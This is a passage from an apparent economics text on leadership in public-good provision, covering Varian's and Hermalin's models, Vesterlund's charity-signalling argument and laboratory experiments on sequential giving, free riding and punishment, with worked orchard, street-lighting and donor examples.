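The difference may have been smaller than the example suggests, with its losses of a quarter or more, because of the order the students chose. If all nine divisions of the tokens were equally common and everybody contributed as the model predicts, giving in turn would lower the average by about 0.5 tokens if the richer player always led, but by only 0.14 if the poorer one did. The observed drop was 0.16, close to the prediction for poorer leaders. This is weak evidence at best, because the students chose their own timing. Pairs who gave in turn may have had different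 endowments from pairs who gave together, and the predicted total depends on the endowments too. A cleaner test would assign the order at random. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that rich people choose to go first in order to give little.

### The advantage of being poor

In the 60–40 example, when the poorer neighbour leads, she gives nothing and spends her whole 0.4 on herself. The richer neighbour then gives 0.3 and has 0.3 left. Both enjoy the same lighting, so he ends up worse off than she does, even though he started with 50% more. If a lower income can be an advantage in this way, people may have a reason to make themselves poorer.

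Konrad (1992), in *The advantage of being poor*, showed that people who know a public good will later depend on voluntary gifts can gain by reducing their disposable income beforehand, because this shifts the burden to others. They need not give first, or give at all. Suppose Bob and Sally have 0.5 each and will contribute to the lighting at the same time next year. This year Bob spends 0.25 on a new kitchen, which he enjoys as much as anything he could buy later. Next year he has 0.25 left and Sally has 0.5, so by the rule for simultaneous giving, he gives nothing and she gives 0.25. He has spent 0.5 on himself and the total contribution is 0.25, the same as if he had led and refused to pay.

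The kitchen example also avoids Vesterlund's objection to Varian, that a leader who gives little at first can always give more later. Bob could still give some of the 0.25 he has left, and Sally can ask him to. But his earlier spending has changed what he will find worthwhile, so he no longer wants to. Sally knows this, so he doesn't need to convince her that he has made his last offer.

Sally can buy a kitchen too. If both see the opportunity, one possible equilibrium is for each to spend 0.2 in advance and then give 0.1. They give 0.2 in total, less than in any row of the first table. Both are worse off than if neither had spent early, but if only one of them didn't spend early, that one would pay more of the cost.

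Konrad found that people have less reason to run down their income if they know that the government will supply enough of the good. Some economists had argued that private giving is a reasonably good alternative where government provision is imperfect. Konrad thought this argument needed reconsidering because the comparison usually leaves out what people did with their money before giving.

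## Do people free ride by moving first in the laboratory?

Varian's prediction depends on the follower giving more when the leader gives less, even though the leader then free rides on the follower's contribution. The standard laboratory game can't test this, so two experiments used falling returns, which give selfish followers a reason to replace what the leader holds back. In both experiments, the players knew what the good was worth to each of them, and the experimenters fixed the order of moves.

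### Two players who are nearly alike

In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) reported the earlier of the two experiments, with 126 students from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin. The students played in pairs for 14 rounds and never met the same partner more than twice. Each could buy up to 20 units of the public good at 10 cents a unit. Acting alone, one player in each pair would do best to buy 9 units and the other to buy 8.

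If the players bought at the same time, the keener one should therefore have paid for all 9 units. If she went first, she should have bought nothing and left the other player to buy 8. The total would fall by only one unit, but the other player would now pay for all of it. Whoever paid would earn 35 cents in the round, and the free rider would earn more than a dollar.

In practice the players shared the cost. When they bought at the same time, the keener player bought 4.4 units on average and the other bought 4.1. When the keener player led, she bought 3.1 and the follower bought 4.0. The average total was 8.55 units when they bought at the same time and 7.15 when one bought first. In the last five rounds the totals were closer, at 7.16 and 6.55. Even in those rounds, only 17% of the sequential games ended with the leader buying nothing and the follower buying 8.

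Andreoni and colleagues concluded that leaders tried to exploit their position early on but that fairness eventually prevailed, and they saw no support for Varian's theory. Itaya and colleagues cite the same experiment as confirming that total contributions are lower when people move in turn. The totals were lower, but the predicted difference of one unit is too small for a convincing test. The split of the cost is much clearer evidence, and it contradicts the theory.

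Followers could resist a leader who bought nothing by buying nothing themselves. Leaders bought nothing in about 27% of the sequential games, and in 31% of those games the follower did the same, giving up 35 cents to deny the leader $1.14. In the 24 games where the leader was generous and bought 8 units or more, followers added only 1.5 units on average, and most added nothing.

A third game shows that followers were reacting to more than the final payoffs. Andreoni and colleagues kept the same payoff table but set the amount of the public good to the larger of the two purchases instead of their sum. Theory again predicts that the leader will buy nothing and the follower will buy 8, with the same earnings as before. This time, pairs did so in 61% of games over the last five rounds. Only 11% of followers whose leader bought nothing also bought nothing, although doing so would have cost them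 the same 35 cents and hurt the leader just as much.

The two games differ in what else the leader could have done. When purchases add up, she could have paid for half, which would have left the follower better off. When only the larger purchase counts, splitting the cost wastes the smaller payment, so there is no good way to share, and followers seem to have resented her less for refusing to pay. One leader who wanted to share alternated between buying 9 units and buying none. Theories in which people care only about how much each player ends up with can't explain this difference, because the follower faced the same choice in both games.

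### A larger difference between the players

Gächter and colleagues made the players less alike, which made Varian's ranking of totals more likely to appear in the results. They recruited 192 students at the University of Nottingham and divided them equally between two versions of the game with 17 tokens. In the first version, the keener player would give 15 tokens alone and the other would give 6. The students kept the same role for 15 rounds. In each round the computer formed new pairs within groups of eight, and students didn't know who their partner was, so they couldn't build a reputation. At the end, each student received a penny per point for one round drawn at random, or £12.69 on average.

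Different students played under each order of moves. The table shows rounded averages over all 15 rounds of the first version.

| Order | Predicted: keener player + other | Keener player gave | Other player gave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 + 0 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 14.3 |
| Less keen player first | 15 + 0 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| Keener player first | 0 + 6 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 10.2 |

Total contributions ranked as Varian's theory implies. They were lowest when the keener player led, and the small difference between the other two orders of play could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.457). However, the drop was about 4 tokens, while the theory predicts 9.

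Only 96 of the 192 students played this version, in groups of eight that never mixed, so each order of moves produced just four independent results. With four results against four, the smallest *p*-value the statistical test can produce is 0.029, and the researchers found that value when they compared the keener-first order with each of the others. Every group in which the keener player led therefore gave less than every group under the other two orders. Contributions fell over time under all three orders, but the ranking stayed the same. In the last five rounds the totals were 12.6, 11.5 and 8.5, though the evidence for a gap between the two sequential orders was weaker by then (*p* = 0.086).

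The individual contributions fit the theory much less well. The theory predicts that when the keener player moves first, her contribution falls from 15 tokens to nothing and the other player's rises from nothing to 6. Her contribution did fall, from 10.5 to 7.7, but the other player's also fell, from 3.8 to 2.5, although Gächter and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause of that second fall. So the total dropped partly because followers did not give more, whereas in Varian's argument they make up part of the leader's reduction. Most leaders did not free ride either. In 240 games, the keener leader gave nothing 31 times and the full 15 tokens 35 times.

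### Punishment by giving less

A follower can punish a leader by contributing less than would maximize his own earnings. If the keener player leads and gives nothing, the follower does best by giving 6 tokens, which earns him 890 points and her 1,340. Giving nothing instead would reduce his earnings by 40 points and hers by 490. He can also punish her more gently by giving 4 tokens, which reduces his earnings by 10 points and hers by 150. Near his best response, the last tokens he contributes earn him barely more than keeping them would, so he loses little by withholding them, while the leader loses the full benefit she was getting from them without contributing.

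Keener followers had more to lose by punishing a leader. If the leader refused to give, a keener follower who gave nothing instead of 15 tokens would lose 300 points and reduce the leader's earnings by 705. Even so, keener followers gave less than their best response in 49% of games, compared with 9% for less keen followers. Both figures rose with experience, to 63% and 20% in the last five rounds. About two-thirds of these punishments came after the leader had given no more than 2 tokens.

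Followers also gave more than their best response in over a quarter of games. These larger gifts didn't cluster after generous first moves, so they don't seem to have been rewards for good leaders. They became rarer as players gained experience, and Gächter and colleagues attribute them at least partly to inexperience.

Punishment weakened the crowding out on which the leader's advantage depends. When the keener player led, the follower was estimated to give about 0.43 tokens less for each token the leader added, instead of a full token less. When the less keen player led, the estimated reduction was 0.04 tokens, too small to distinguish from zero. A leader who held back therefore could not count on the follower to make up the difference.

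Gächter and colleagues calculated how much more the keener leader would earn by giving nothing than by giving 15 tokens. She would earn 17% more with a selfish follower, but only 3% more with the average follower, who gave only about 4 tokens when the leader gave nothing. Even a completely selfish leader would therefore have little reason to give nothing.

Fear of punishment probably doesn't explain all of the leaders' generosity. The keener leaders gave nothing in 13 of the 160 games in the first ten rounds and in 18 of the 80 games in the last five, so refusals and punishment became more common together. Some leaders may have started out wanting to be fair, or without seeing how they could profit from going first. On average, refusing still paid slightly better than giving 15, and more leaders may have discovered this as they played.

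### When fairness needs a generous follower

In the second version of the game, the less keen player would give only 2 tokens on his own, so he should give nothing and the keener player should give 15, whatever the order of moves. The average total was close to 15 and hardly varied with the order: 14.6 when both players moved at the same time, 14.4 when the less keen player moved first and 14.1 when the keener player moved first.

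But the order did change how much each player contributed. When the less keen player led, he gave 4.2 tokens and the keener player gave 10.2. When the keener player led, she was expected to contribute, and she gave 13.1 tokens while he gave only 1.0.

Gächter and colleagues explain the difference by what each follower would have to do to make the outcome fairer. A keener follower can punish a stingy leader by giving less, so the leader has a reason to contribute something. When the keener player leads, the follower already wants to give nothing and so has almost nothing to withhold. To share the cost, he would have to reward the leader by giving more than is in his own interest. Few followers did this, and they made their best response in 73% of games overall and 81% in the last five rounds.

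Followers could have been fair while giving up few points. If the leader gives 12 tokens and the follower adds 3, she earns 1,300 points and he earns 1,320. If he adds nothing, he earns 1,370 and she earns 1,135. Adding 3 tokens therefore raises her earnings by 165 points and lowers his by 50. Punishers gave up even fewer points relative to the effect they had, which may partly explain why punishment was more common.

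This result also qualifies Andreoni and colleagues' argument that the selfish prediction tends to fail when another outcome is both more equal and better for the player who loses out. Such outcomes were available in all of the Nottingham games, but players moved towards them much less when the keener player led in the second version. It seems that the disadvantaged player also needs a way to punish, and a leader who has already contributed doesn't have one.

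The next table gives average earnings over all 15 rounds in the sequential games, with the predicted figures in brackets.

| Player | Earnings when leading | Earnings when following |
|---|---|---|
| Keener, first version | 1,203 (1,340) | 1,293 (1,150) |
| Less keen, first version | 1,269 (1,555) | 1,228 (890) |
| Keener, second version | 1,164 (1,150) | 1,321 (1,150) |
| Less keen, second version | 1,219 (1,470) | 1,373 (1,470) |

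In theory, both players in the first version earn much more by leading than by following. In the experiment, the keener player earned less as leader than as follower, though the evidence for that difference is weak (*p* = 0.086). The less keen player earned slightly more by leading, and the advantage grew to 117 points in the last five rounds, far below the predicted 665. In the second version, where the order should have made no difference to earnings, both players earned clearly more by following.

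### Letting players choose when to give

If people don't gain by giving first, those who can choose their timing may never produce the harmful order. Nosenzo and Sefton tested this with two sets of rules. Under the first, players know each other's timing before they give, and the order should be favourable. Under the second, each player either commits to an amount straight away, without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or waits to see what the other has done.

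The street-lighting example shows why the second set of rules is more dangerous. Bob, who cares less about lighting, never loses by waiting. If Sally has already committed to an amount, he can choose his best response to it. If she has waited too, they give at the same time and she pays for everything, which is as good for him as leading. Sally can therefore expect him to wait. She gets 2.08 by committing to give nothing and only 0.30 by waiting too, so she commits, and the total given falls from 3 to 2.

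Nosenzo and Sefton found that players behaved much the same under both sets of rules. The keener player seldom committed first, even where the theory predicted it, and players mostly put off committing. When the keener player did commit first, total contributions were lower, as Varian's theory implies.

Players may delay out of caution. If Sally commits to nothing and Bob turns out to have done the same, the street stays dark, and she can't change her mind. According to Itaya and colleagues' summary, Nosenzo and Sefton argued that such mistakes could deter risk-averse players. They also showed that both waiting can be an equilibrium if players dislike unequal payoffs. The players then give at the same time, and the group avoids the loss that a keen leader would cause.

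Together, the experiments support Varian's ranking of totals when one player is clearly keener than the other but not so keen that she would pay in any order. A fundraiser facing two such donors should still avoid asking the keener one to commit first. The experiments don't support his prediction that one person will pay for everything, except where that person leads and the follower has nothing to withhold. Going first brought little or no profit, so a keen donor has less reason to do it than the theory suggests.

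The ranking may not carry over to other kinds of public good. Gächter and colleagues reviewed several experiments with the standard game in which followers gave more after generous leaders, but total contributions were at best slightly higher than when everyone gave at once. Some goods, such as a bridge, are worth nothing until contributions reach a threshold. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) cites experiments with such goods, going back to 1990, in which groups did better by contributing in turn. The players in Wisconsin and Nottingham also had a table showing exactly what each contribution would earn them, so followers could learn nothing about the good's value from the leader's contribution.

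## How can a leader who knows more persuade others by acting first?

In Varian's model, the follower knows what the public good is worth to him. Hermalin asked what happens when only the leader knows the return on the team's effort.

Suppose Bob and Sally can pick apples in a large abandoned orchard and will split the money equally. Sally has walked round it and knows how good this year's crop is, but Bob hasn't. She picks on Saturday, and he decides how long to pick on Sunday after seeing how long she worked. This example fits better than street lighting, where each new lamp makes the next one less useful.

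In general, a team has *N* members, and if they put in efforts *e*₁ to *e_N*, they earn

*V* = *θ*(*e*₁ + … + *e_N*).

Here *θ* is what an hour's work brings in. Each member's payoff is *V*/*N* minus *e*²/2, the burden of their own effort, so every hour is more tiring than the one before. Contracts can depend on the team's total earnings but not on *θ* or on anyone's effort, so the team can't pay people by the hour.

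If everyone knows *θ*, a member gains *θ*/*N* from each hour he or she works, whatever the others do. The member stops after *θ*/*N* hours, when the cost of further work reaches that gain. When *θ* is $10, Bob and Sally each pick for 5 hours. But an hour's picking earns $10 for the two of them together, so they would be better off if each picked for 10 hours. That would raise their joint surplus (the money they earn minus the cost of their effort) from $75 to $100. This is ordinary free riding, and it doesn't arise from any difference in what Bob and Sally know.

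### Why Bob ignores what Sally says

Bob works half as many hours as the number of dollars he thinks an hour is worth. If Sally tells him that an hour is worth $20 and he believes her, he will pick for 10 hours. Even if an hour is really worth $4, she still gets $2 from each one he works, and his tiredness doesn't affect her. She gains when he works longer, however good or bad the crop is, so she would always claim that it was excellent.

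Bob can work out that Sally has a reason to exaggerate. Hermalin (2014) explains in *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?* that followers who expect the leader to make the highest possible claim will disregard it and keep their original estimate. Sally is therefore no better off being honest than dishonest, because Bob can't tell which she is being.

### How her effort reveals the truth

Now let Bob watch. Suppose followers expect the leader to work *kθ* hours, where *k* is some fixed number. When they see her work *e* hours, they infer that *θ* is *e*/*k*, and each of them works *e*/(*kN*) hours. The leader's payoff is then

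(*θ*/*N*)[*e* + (*N* − 1)*e*/(*kN*)] − *e*²/2.

If she works another hour, she gets her share of what it earns, plus her share of what the followers earn by working longer in response. She stops when the two together equal the cost of more work:

(*θ*/*N*)[1 + (*N* − 1)/(*kN*)] = *e*.

The followers' expectation also has to be correct, so *e* must equal *kθ*. Substituting this and cancelling *θ* gives *k*² − *k*/*N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*² = 0, and the positive solution is

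*k* = [1 + √(4*N* − 3)]/(2*N*).

For two people, *k* is about 0.81. When an hour is worth $10, Sally picks for 8.1 hours, and Bob correctly infers this value and picks for 5 hours.

The next table shows why Sally doesn't cheat. It gives her payoff if she works the 3.2 hours that Bob associates with a $4 crop or the 8.1 hours that he associates with a $10 crop.

| True value of an hour | Sally works 3.2 hours | Sally works 8.1 hours |
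|---|---|---|
| $4 | $5.24 | −$6.54 |
| $10 | $20.94 | $32.73 |

A long day is equally tiring for the leader in any year, but when the crop is good, both her long day and the extra work it prompts from Bob earn more. If the crop were poor, the effort of making it look good to Bob would outweigh anything she could gain.

The formula applies when *θ* can take any value from zero up. If an hour could never be worth less than $4, Sally would work 2 hours in a $4 year, as she would if Bob knew the value, because he couldn't believe an hour was worth any less. She would overwork only in better years.

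Hermalin also analysed a case with two possible values, one good and one bad. According to Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, followers then believe the good news only if the leader works harder than she would if everyone knew it. In the orchard, she has to do this when the good value is less than three times the bad one. If an hour is worth either $4 or $10, Sally has to pick for about 5.5 hours to prove that it is worth $10, because in a $4 year she would be willing to pick for any shorter time to make the others believe it was a $10 year. If the bad value is only $2, the 5 hours she would have picked anyway are enough to prove it.

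### Why the pair can gain from a secret

Surprisingly, the two people do better when one of them knows less. With *θ* equal to $10, their joint surplus is about $86 when Sally leads and $75 when both know the crop. In general, the surplus is 0.86*θ*² in the first case and 0.75*θ*² in the second, and the maximum is *θ*².

Sally picks for longer than she would if Bob knew the crop's value, because she is tempted to exaggerate it and he allows for that. If he knew the crop was worth $10, she would pick for 5 hours. Suppose he therefore took 5 hours of picking as proof of a $10 crop. He would then pick an extra hour for every extra hour she picked, so she would pick for 10 hours and he would wrongly conclude that the crop was worth $20. He therefore has to discount her hours, which means she has to pick for 8.1 hours to convince him that the crop is worth $10. If she picked for only 5, he would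 think it was worth about $6.20 and pick for only 3.1 hours.

Bob works exactly as long as he would have if he had known the truth. The whole gain comes from Sally's extra 3.1 hours, which earn $31 and cost her about $20 in effort. Overwork like this is worthwhile only because free riding otherwise leaves people working too little.

The secret helps the pair only if Bob can see her work. The next table gives average payoffs when every value of *θ* from $0 to $20 is equally likely.

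| | Sally | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Sally knows *θ*, and Bob can't see her work | $41.7 | $45.8 | $87.5 |
| Both know *θ* | $50.0 | $50.0 | $100.0 |
| Only Sally knows *θ*, and Bob sees her work | $43.6 | $70.6 | $114.2 |
| Both work the efficient amount | $66.7 | $66.7 | $133.3 |

Bob gains more from the secret than the pair does together, so Sally would be better off if he knew what she knows. She would show him round the orchard if she could, and the pair would then lose the advantage of the secret. Hermalin's result therefore depends on the leader having information she can't prove. It also doesn't explain why anyone would agree to lead. Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, found that leaders earn less than their followers when shares are equal, and points out that a fixed payment to the leader could make up for this without changing how hard anyone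 works.

### Larger teams and unequal shares

The leader's advantage in persuading others doesn't grow in proportion to the team. In the table below, efforts are multiples of *θ* and surpluses are multiples of *θ*².

| Members | Leader's effort | Each follower's effort | Surplus, *θ* known to all | Surplus with a leader | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
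| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 25.00 |

In a team of ten, the leader works three and a half times as hard as she would if everyone knew *θ*, and the surplus rises by about a fifth. But the other nine free ride just as much. In a team of fifty, the surplus is less than a twentieth of what it could be, with or without a leader.

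Changing the shares helps somewhat. Sally works both for her share of the money and to influence Bob, who works only for his share. Zhou's results imply that the best division for a pair gives the leader a third and the follower two thirds. Each then works 0.67*θ*, and the joint surplus rises to 0.89*θ*². In a large team, an equal share is so small that the leader has little reason to influence anyone. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2008), in *Economists' Perspectives on Leadership*, report Hermalin's finding that the leader's share should be proportionately smaller in small organizations and larger in large ones. With the effort costs used here, the leader should get less than an equal share in teams of up to six members and more in teams of seven or more.

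Bolton and colleagues also suggest that very high pay makes it harder for chief executives to lead by example, because employees conclude that the boss is working for the money. In the model, followers know the leader's share and allow for it when they interpret her effort, so this problem doesn't arise. It does arise if they are unsure what she earns or how much she minds working. For example, Sally's long Saturday in the orchard is weaker evidence of a good crop if she might just enjoy picking apples.

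### Giving a gift instead of working

Sally could also try to convince Bob by giving him something. Hermalin called this leading by sacrifice, and Wallis and colleagues repeat some of his examples, in which a team leader buys pizza and coffee for people who work evenings or promises a big party when a project is finished. Followers reason that the leader wouldn't spend the money unless she knew their work was worthwhile.

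Suppose Bob can't see Sally pick, but she can give him cash beforehand. If she convinces him that an hour is worth a dollar more, he works half an hour longer, and her half of what he earns in that time is *θ*/4. To stop her from exaggerating, the gift has to rise by *θ*/4 for each extra dollar she claims an hour is worth, which makes it *θ*²/8 in total. In a year when an hour is worth $10, she gives him $12.50. He believes her, and both work for 5 hours.

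| In a $10 year | Sally | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know *θ* | $37.5 | $37.5 | $75.0 |
| Sally gives Bob cash | $25.0 | $50.0 | $75.0 |
| Sally works where Bob can see | $32.7 | $53.0 | $85.7 |

The gift moves money from one to the other and adds nothing to what they earn. Both prefer the signal to be work. It is cheaper for Sally because she gets half of what her extra hours bring in, and Bob gets the other half, which is worth more to him than the cash. If she proved her point by burning $12.50, the joint surplus would fall to $62.50. (The experiment in *Leadership in Teams* nonetheless found that a sacrifice signalled truthfully when the follower didn't receive it, and not when he did.)

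A gift can still be useful when followers can't observe the leader's work or when her work would add little. But a first donation to a charity is more like Sally's picking than like her cash, because the money goes to the public good and not to the other donors.

### When words can work

Wallis and colleagues object that the model leaves out what leaders say. Hermalin cited Martin Luther King walking at the head of civil rights marches as a case of leading by example, but King's speeches surely moved some of his followers too.

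A leader's words can persuade followers if she has a reputation to lose. *Leading for the long term* (Hermalin, 2007) extended the model to a leader who deals with followers repeatedly, and Hermalin later wrote that the main finding of this line of work is that leaders would like a reputation for always reporting honestly. In the orchard, if Bob and Sally pick every year, he can work out from the takings whether she told the truth. Being believed is worth about $6.40 a year to her on average, because she no longer has to overwork to convince him. Her most profitable lie, telling him that a $10 crop is worth $20, would gain her $25. If he never believed her again, she would lose that much in about four years, so she has a reason to stay honest only if she cares a good deal about later years. If they otherwise treated each year separately, her reputation would leave the pair about $14 a year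 worse off, because she would stop overworking.

In *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, Hermalin lets some followers respond to emotional appeals, while the rest are rational. The leader gives a speech when *θ* is low and leads by example when it is high. Rational followers therefore take a speech as bad news, but less so when the leader is charismatic, because she would also give speeches when *θ* is fairly high. Hermalin thinks this makes charisma a mixed blessing, because a charismatic leader is tempted to give speeches when she could be working.

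A different contract can also make the leader honest. Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2016), in *How to share it out*, proposed dividing the team's earnings partly by a ranking of who worked hardest. Members compete for a larger share, which restores the incentive to work that an equal split takes away. With the right rule, the leader shares what she knows and everyone works the efficient amount. But this requires a measure of relative effort that a contract can refer to, and Hermalin assumed there was none.

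### Telling followers less

Bob learns the exact value of the crop because Sally can choose any number of hours. Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007) found in *Leadership and Information* that a team may do better still if the leader's action reveals only part of what she knows. In their model, members decide only whether to take part.

Suppose Bob and Sally must each pick for a whole day or stay at home, and they split whatever is earned equally. A day's picking costs each of them $6 in effort and earns $4, $10 or $20, with equal probability. If both know the amount is $10, neither picks, because a $5 share doesn't cover the $6 cost. Yet if both picked, each would be $4 better off than if both stayed at home.

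If only Sally knows what the crop is worth, Bob has to judge by whether she picks. When she does, he can rule out the $4 crop, and the other two average $15. His half would be $7.50, which is more than $6, so he picks too. Sally expects him to copy her, so she picks whenever a day earns more than $6, and they both work in exactly the years when they should. If Bob had known about the $10 crop, he would have stayed at home that year, and both would have been worse off. He averages $6 a year when he doesn't know the crop's value, compared with $4.67 when he does.

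Komai (2007) concludes in *Leading the Ignorant* that a team may want only one person to have information, even when sharing it costs nothing, because the others then can't tell when they would gain by defecting.

This only works if following the leader is worthwhile on average. If a third person joins and the money is split three ways, a follower's share of $15 is only $5, which is less than the $6 cost of picking, so it no longer pays to copy Sally every time. Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, found that large organizations are more likely to have this problem, and that when they do, followers ignore the leader and the results are very inefficient. Their remedies include appointing several leaders, or one for whom acting is especially costly. If a day's picking cost Sally $12, she would pick only in $20 years. The other two would know this and follow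 her, since a third of $20 is more than $6. The drawback is that nobody would pick in the $10 years.

### Chains of leaders

With a single leader, the followers have nobody to convince, so they work no harder than if they knew *θ*. Zhou asked what would happen if some of them had followers of their own. Suppose Carol joins Bob and Sally and can see how long Bob works but not how long Sally does. Bob now has to convince Carol, just as Sally has to convince him. In the next table, efforts are again multiples of *θ*, the surplus is a multiple of *θ*², and the three share the money equally.

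| What the members can see | Sally | Bob | Carol | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows *θ* | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Bob and Carol both see Sally | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Bob sees Sally, and Carol sees only Bob | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.14 |

Sally works harder in the chain because Bob responds more strongly to what she does. The arrangement would fail if Carol could see Sally, because Bob's effort would no longer affect what Carol believed.

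Zhou proved that when the shares are chosen well, a chain produces a larger surplus than any other hierarchy, and it makes the most difference in large teams. Even with equal shares, it achieves at least 42% of the best possible surplus however many members there are, while a single leader of fifty people achieves about 4%. The leader's own payoff is also higher than when everybody watches her directly, which gives her more reason to find out what *θ* is in the first place. (She still looks into it less than the team would like, because most of the benefit goes to others.)

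Two informed leaders at the top are less reliable. Suppose Sally and Bob both know *θ*, and Carol goes by whichever of them seems less optimistic. In one possible equilibrium, both work hard to convince her. In another, both work only as hard as they would if she already knew *θ*, and the team gains nothing.

Zhou suggests that a charity could raise more by asking donors one after another and showing each of them only the gift just before theirs. Charities normally announce a large first donation to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with this suggestion. The scheme would also require all the donors to give in turn, without being able to find out about any other earlier gifts, so it is better taken as a limit on what signalling can achieve than as practical advice.

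### If the orchard were small

All of these results rest on the assumption that one person's effort doesn't reduce the value of another's. Hermalin chose this assumption to isolate the effect of information. When everyone knows *θ*, each member's best level of effort doesn't depend on what the others do, so the order in which they act makes no difference. Any gain from having a leader must then come from what the followers learn.

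The assumption is reasonable for a large orchard. In a small one, Sally would strip the low branches on Saturday and leave Bob the fruit that takes longer to reach. Her long day would still be evidence of a good crop, but it would also leave less of it for him, so he might pick for more or fewer hours depending on which effect was larger. The same is true of street lighting. If Sally pays for several lamps, Bob may conclude that the street is more dangerous than he thought, but he also has fewer dark corners to light.

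## When does a large first gift attract other gifts instead of replacing them?

Sally's street lamps reduce the need for Bob's money, but they are also evidence that lighting is worth paying for, which may lead him to give more. He may also give more if he feels uncomfortable giving nothing when she has given so much. Varian's model includes only the reduced need and Hermalin's includes only the evidence, so neither shows whether Bob will give more or less when all three reasons apply.

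Suppose Sally gives *g* and Bob gives *b*. One more dollar of lighting is worth *v* − *s*(*g* + *b*) to Bob, where *s* is the rate at which returns fall. It costs him 1 + *kb*, because each dollar is harder to spare than the one before. If he gives less than Sally, the gap adds *c*(*g* − *b*) to his wish to give. Finally, each extra dollar from Sally raises *v* by *n*, because he takes it as good news about the lighting. Bob stops giving when the benefit and the discomfort together equal the cost. If Sally then gives one more dollar, his gift changes by

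(*n* + *c* − *s*)/(*s* + *k* + *c*).

The fraction's denominator is always positive, so Bob gives more if the news and the wish to match outweigh the fall in returns. The table gives examples with *k* = 1.

| What Bob reacts to | *s* | *n* | *c* | Change in his gift per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less need | 1 | 0 | 0 | −50 cents |
| Less need, some news | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −25 cents |
| Less need, some news, wish to match | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +17 cents |
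| Less need, strong news | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | +25 cents |
| Some news, returns that don't fall | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +50 cents |

In every row, the total rises when Sally gives more, because Bob cuts his gift by less than she adds, if he cuts it at all. In the last row, her gift doesn't reduce his need to give, so even weak evidence from it that giving is worthwhile raises his gift. Hermalin's large orchard and the standard laboratory game both belong in this row. A leader who attracts followers in these cases might not do so where each added dollar does less good than the one before.

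### How much news is in a dollar?

Sally is tempted to exaggerate the lighting's value, which limits how much Bob can learn from her gift. Suppose he gets a benefit of *θ* ln *G* from the lighting, she gets 1.5 times as much, and only she knows *θ*, which lies between 2 and 4. As in Varian's model, she can give only once.

Bob adds money until the last dollar of lighting is worth $1 to him, so it is worth $1.50 to Sally. If he raised his target for the total by a full dollar whenever she gave a dollar, she would be paying $1 for something worth $1.50. She would then keep giving regardless of what she knew about *θ*, and Bob would learn nothing about it from her gift. She stops being tempted to exaggerate only if each dollar she gives raises his target by 67 cents. Since she has already supplied the full dollar, he cuts his own gift by 33 cents.

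| *θ* | Sally gives | Bob gives | Total | Total if Bob couldn't see her gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Bob learns the exact truth from Sally's gift, but the total is a third lower than if she had given in secret and paid for everything herself. Vesterlund notes more generally that if Hermalin's leader gave to an ordinary public good and could commit to a single gift, a charity would often do better not to announce that gift.

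The result depends on how keen the leader is. If Sally and Bob were equally keen, the news from her gift and the lower need for his would cancel out, and he would give $2 however much she gave. If she were only half as keen as he is, each dollar she gave would raise his target by $2 and his own gift by $1. A gift of a given size is therefore most persuasive when the giver has little to gain from the gifts that follow.

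### Why a convincing gift has to be unusually large

Vesterlund's own model drops the assumption that the first donor can give only once. Two donors each have an income of, say, $100. A donor's payoff is the square root of private spending plus, if the charity is good, the square root of the total given. Gifts to a bad charity add nothing to either donor's payoff. Both donors think the charity is equally likely to be good or bad, and the first donor can pay to find out which it is.

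| If the charity is good | First donor gives | Second donor gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither donor knows | $11.1 | $11.1 | $22.2 |
| Both know | $33.3 | $33.3 | $66.7 |
| Only the first knows, and the charity announces her gift | $42.9 | $28.6 | $71.4 |

If both donors knew the charity was good, each would give $33.3. But a second donor who doesn't know can't treat a first gift of $33.3 as proof, because a first donor who had never looked into the charity would also give that much to raise the second gift from $11.1 to $33.3. This bluff stops being worthwhile at $42.9. A first donor who knows the charity is good is still willing to give that much, because she is sure the money will do some good, while the bluffer thinks there is only an even chance that it will.

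The second donor's gift rises from $11.1 to $28.6. If he learned that the charity was good while the first donor still gave only $11.1, he would give $44.4. But she gives an extra $31.7 to convince him, and he gives $15.9 less in response. Her larger gift therefore attracts money compared with what he would give if nobody knew the charity's quality, but replaces money compared with what he would give if everybody knew. The total is still higher than if everybody knew, because he cuts his gift by only half of what she adds.

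This only happens if a donor finds it worthwhile to investigate the charity. If investigating costs more than about $19, neither donor does it, and announcing the first gift changes nothing. If it costs less than about $5, there is also an equilibrium in which the charity does not announce the first gift. The first donor then investigates and gives nearly $50 to a good charity, while the second relies on her and gives nothing. Vesterlund considers this equilibrium less likely, because a good charity raises more by announcing the first gift.

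### Why the rich give first

Professional fundraisers do the opposite of what Varian's model recommends. Andreoni (2006), in *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising*, quotes a standard handbook's advice to approach the people capable of the largest gifts first and to look for a lead gift of at least 10% of the goal. Vesterlund's conclusion that a good charity raises the most if its richest or keenest donor gives first supports this practice. Once donors know this, they suspect a charity that passes over its richest supporter of hiding something.

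Her two-donor example doesn't support this for income. Suppose one donor has $120, the other has $80, and investigating costs almost nothing. A good charity then raises about $67 if the richer donor leads and $75 if the poorer one does. The poorer donor has more to gain from bluffing because her partner has more money to give. To be believed, she therefore has to give $30 instead of the $13 she would otherwise have given. The richer donor can convince her partner with the $53 she would have given anyway. If their incomes are nearly equal, the order makes no difference to the total.

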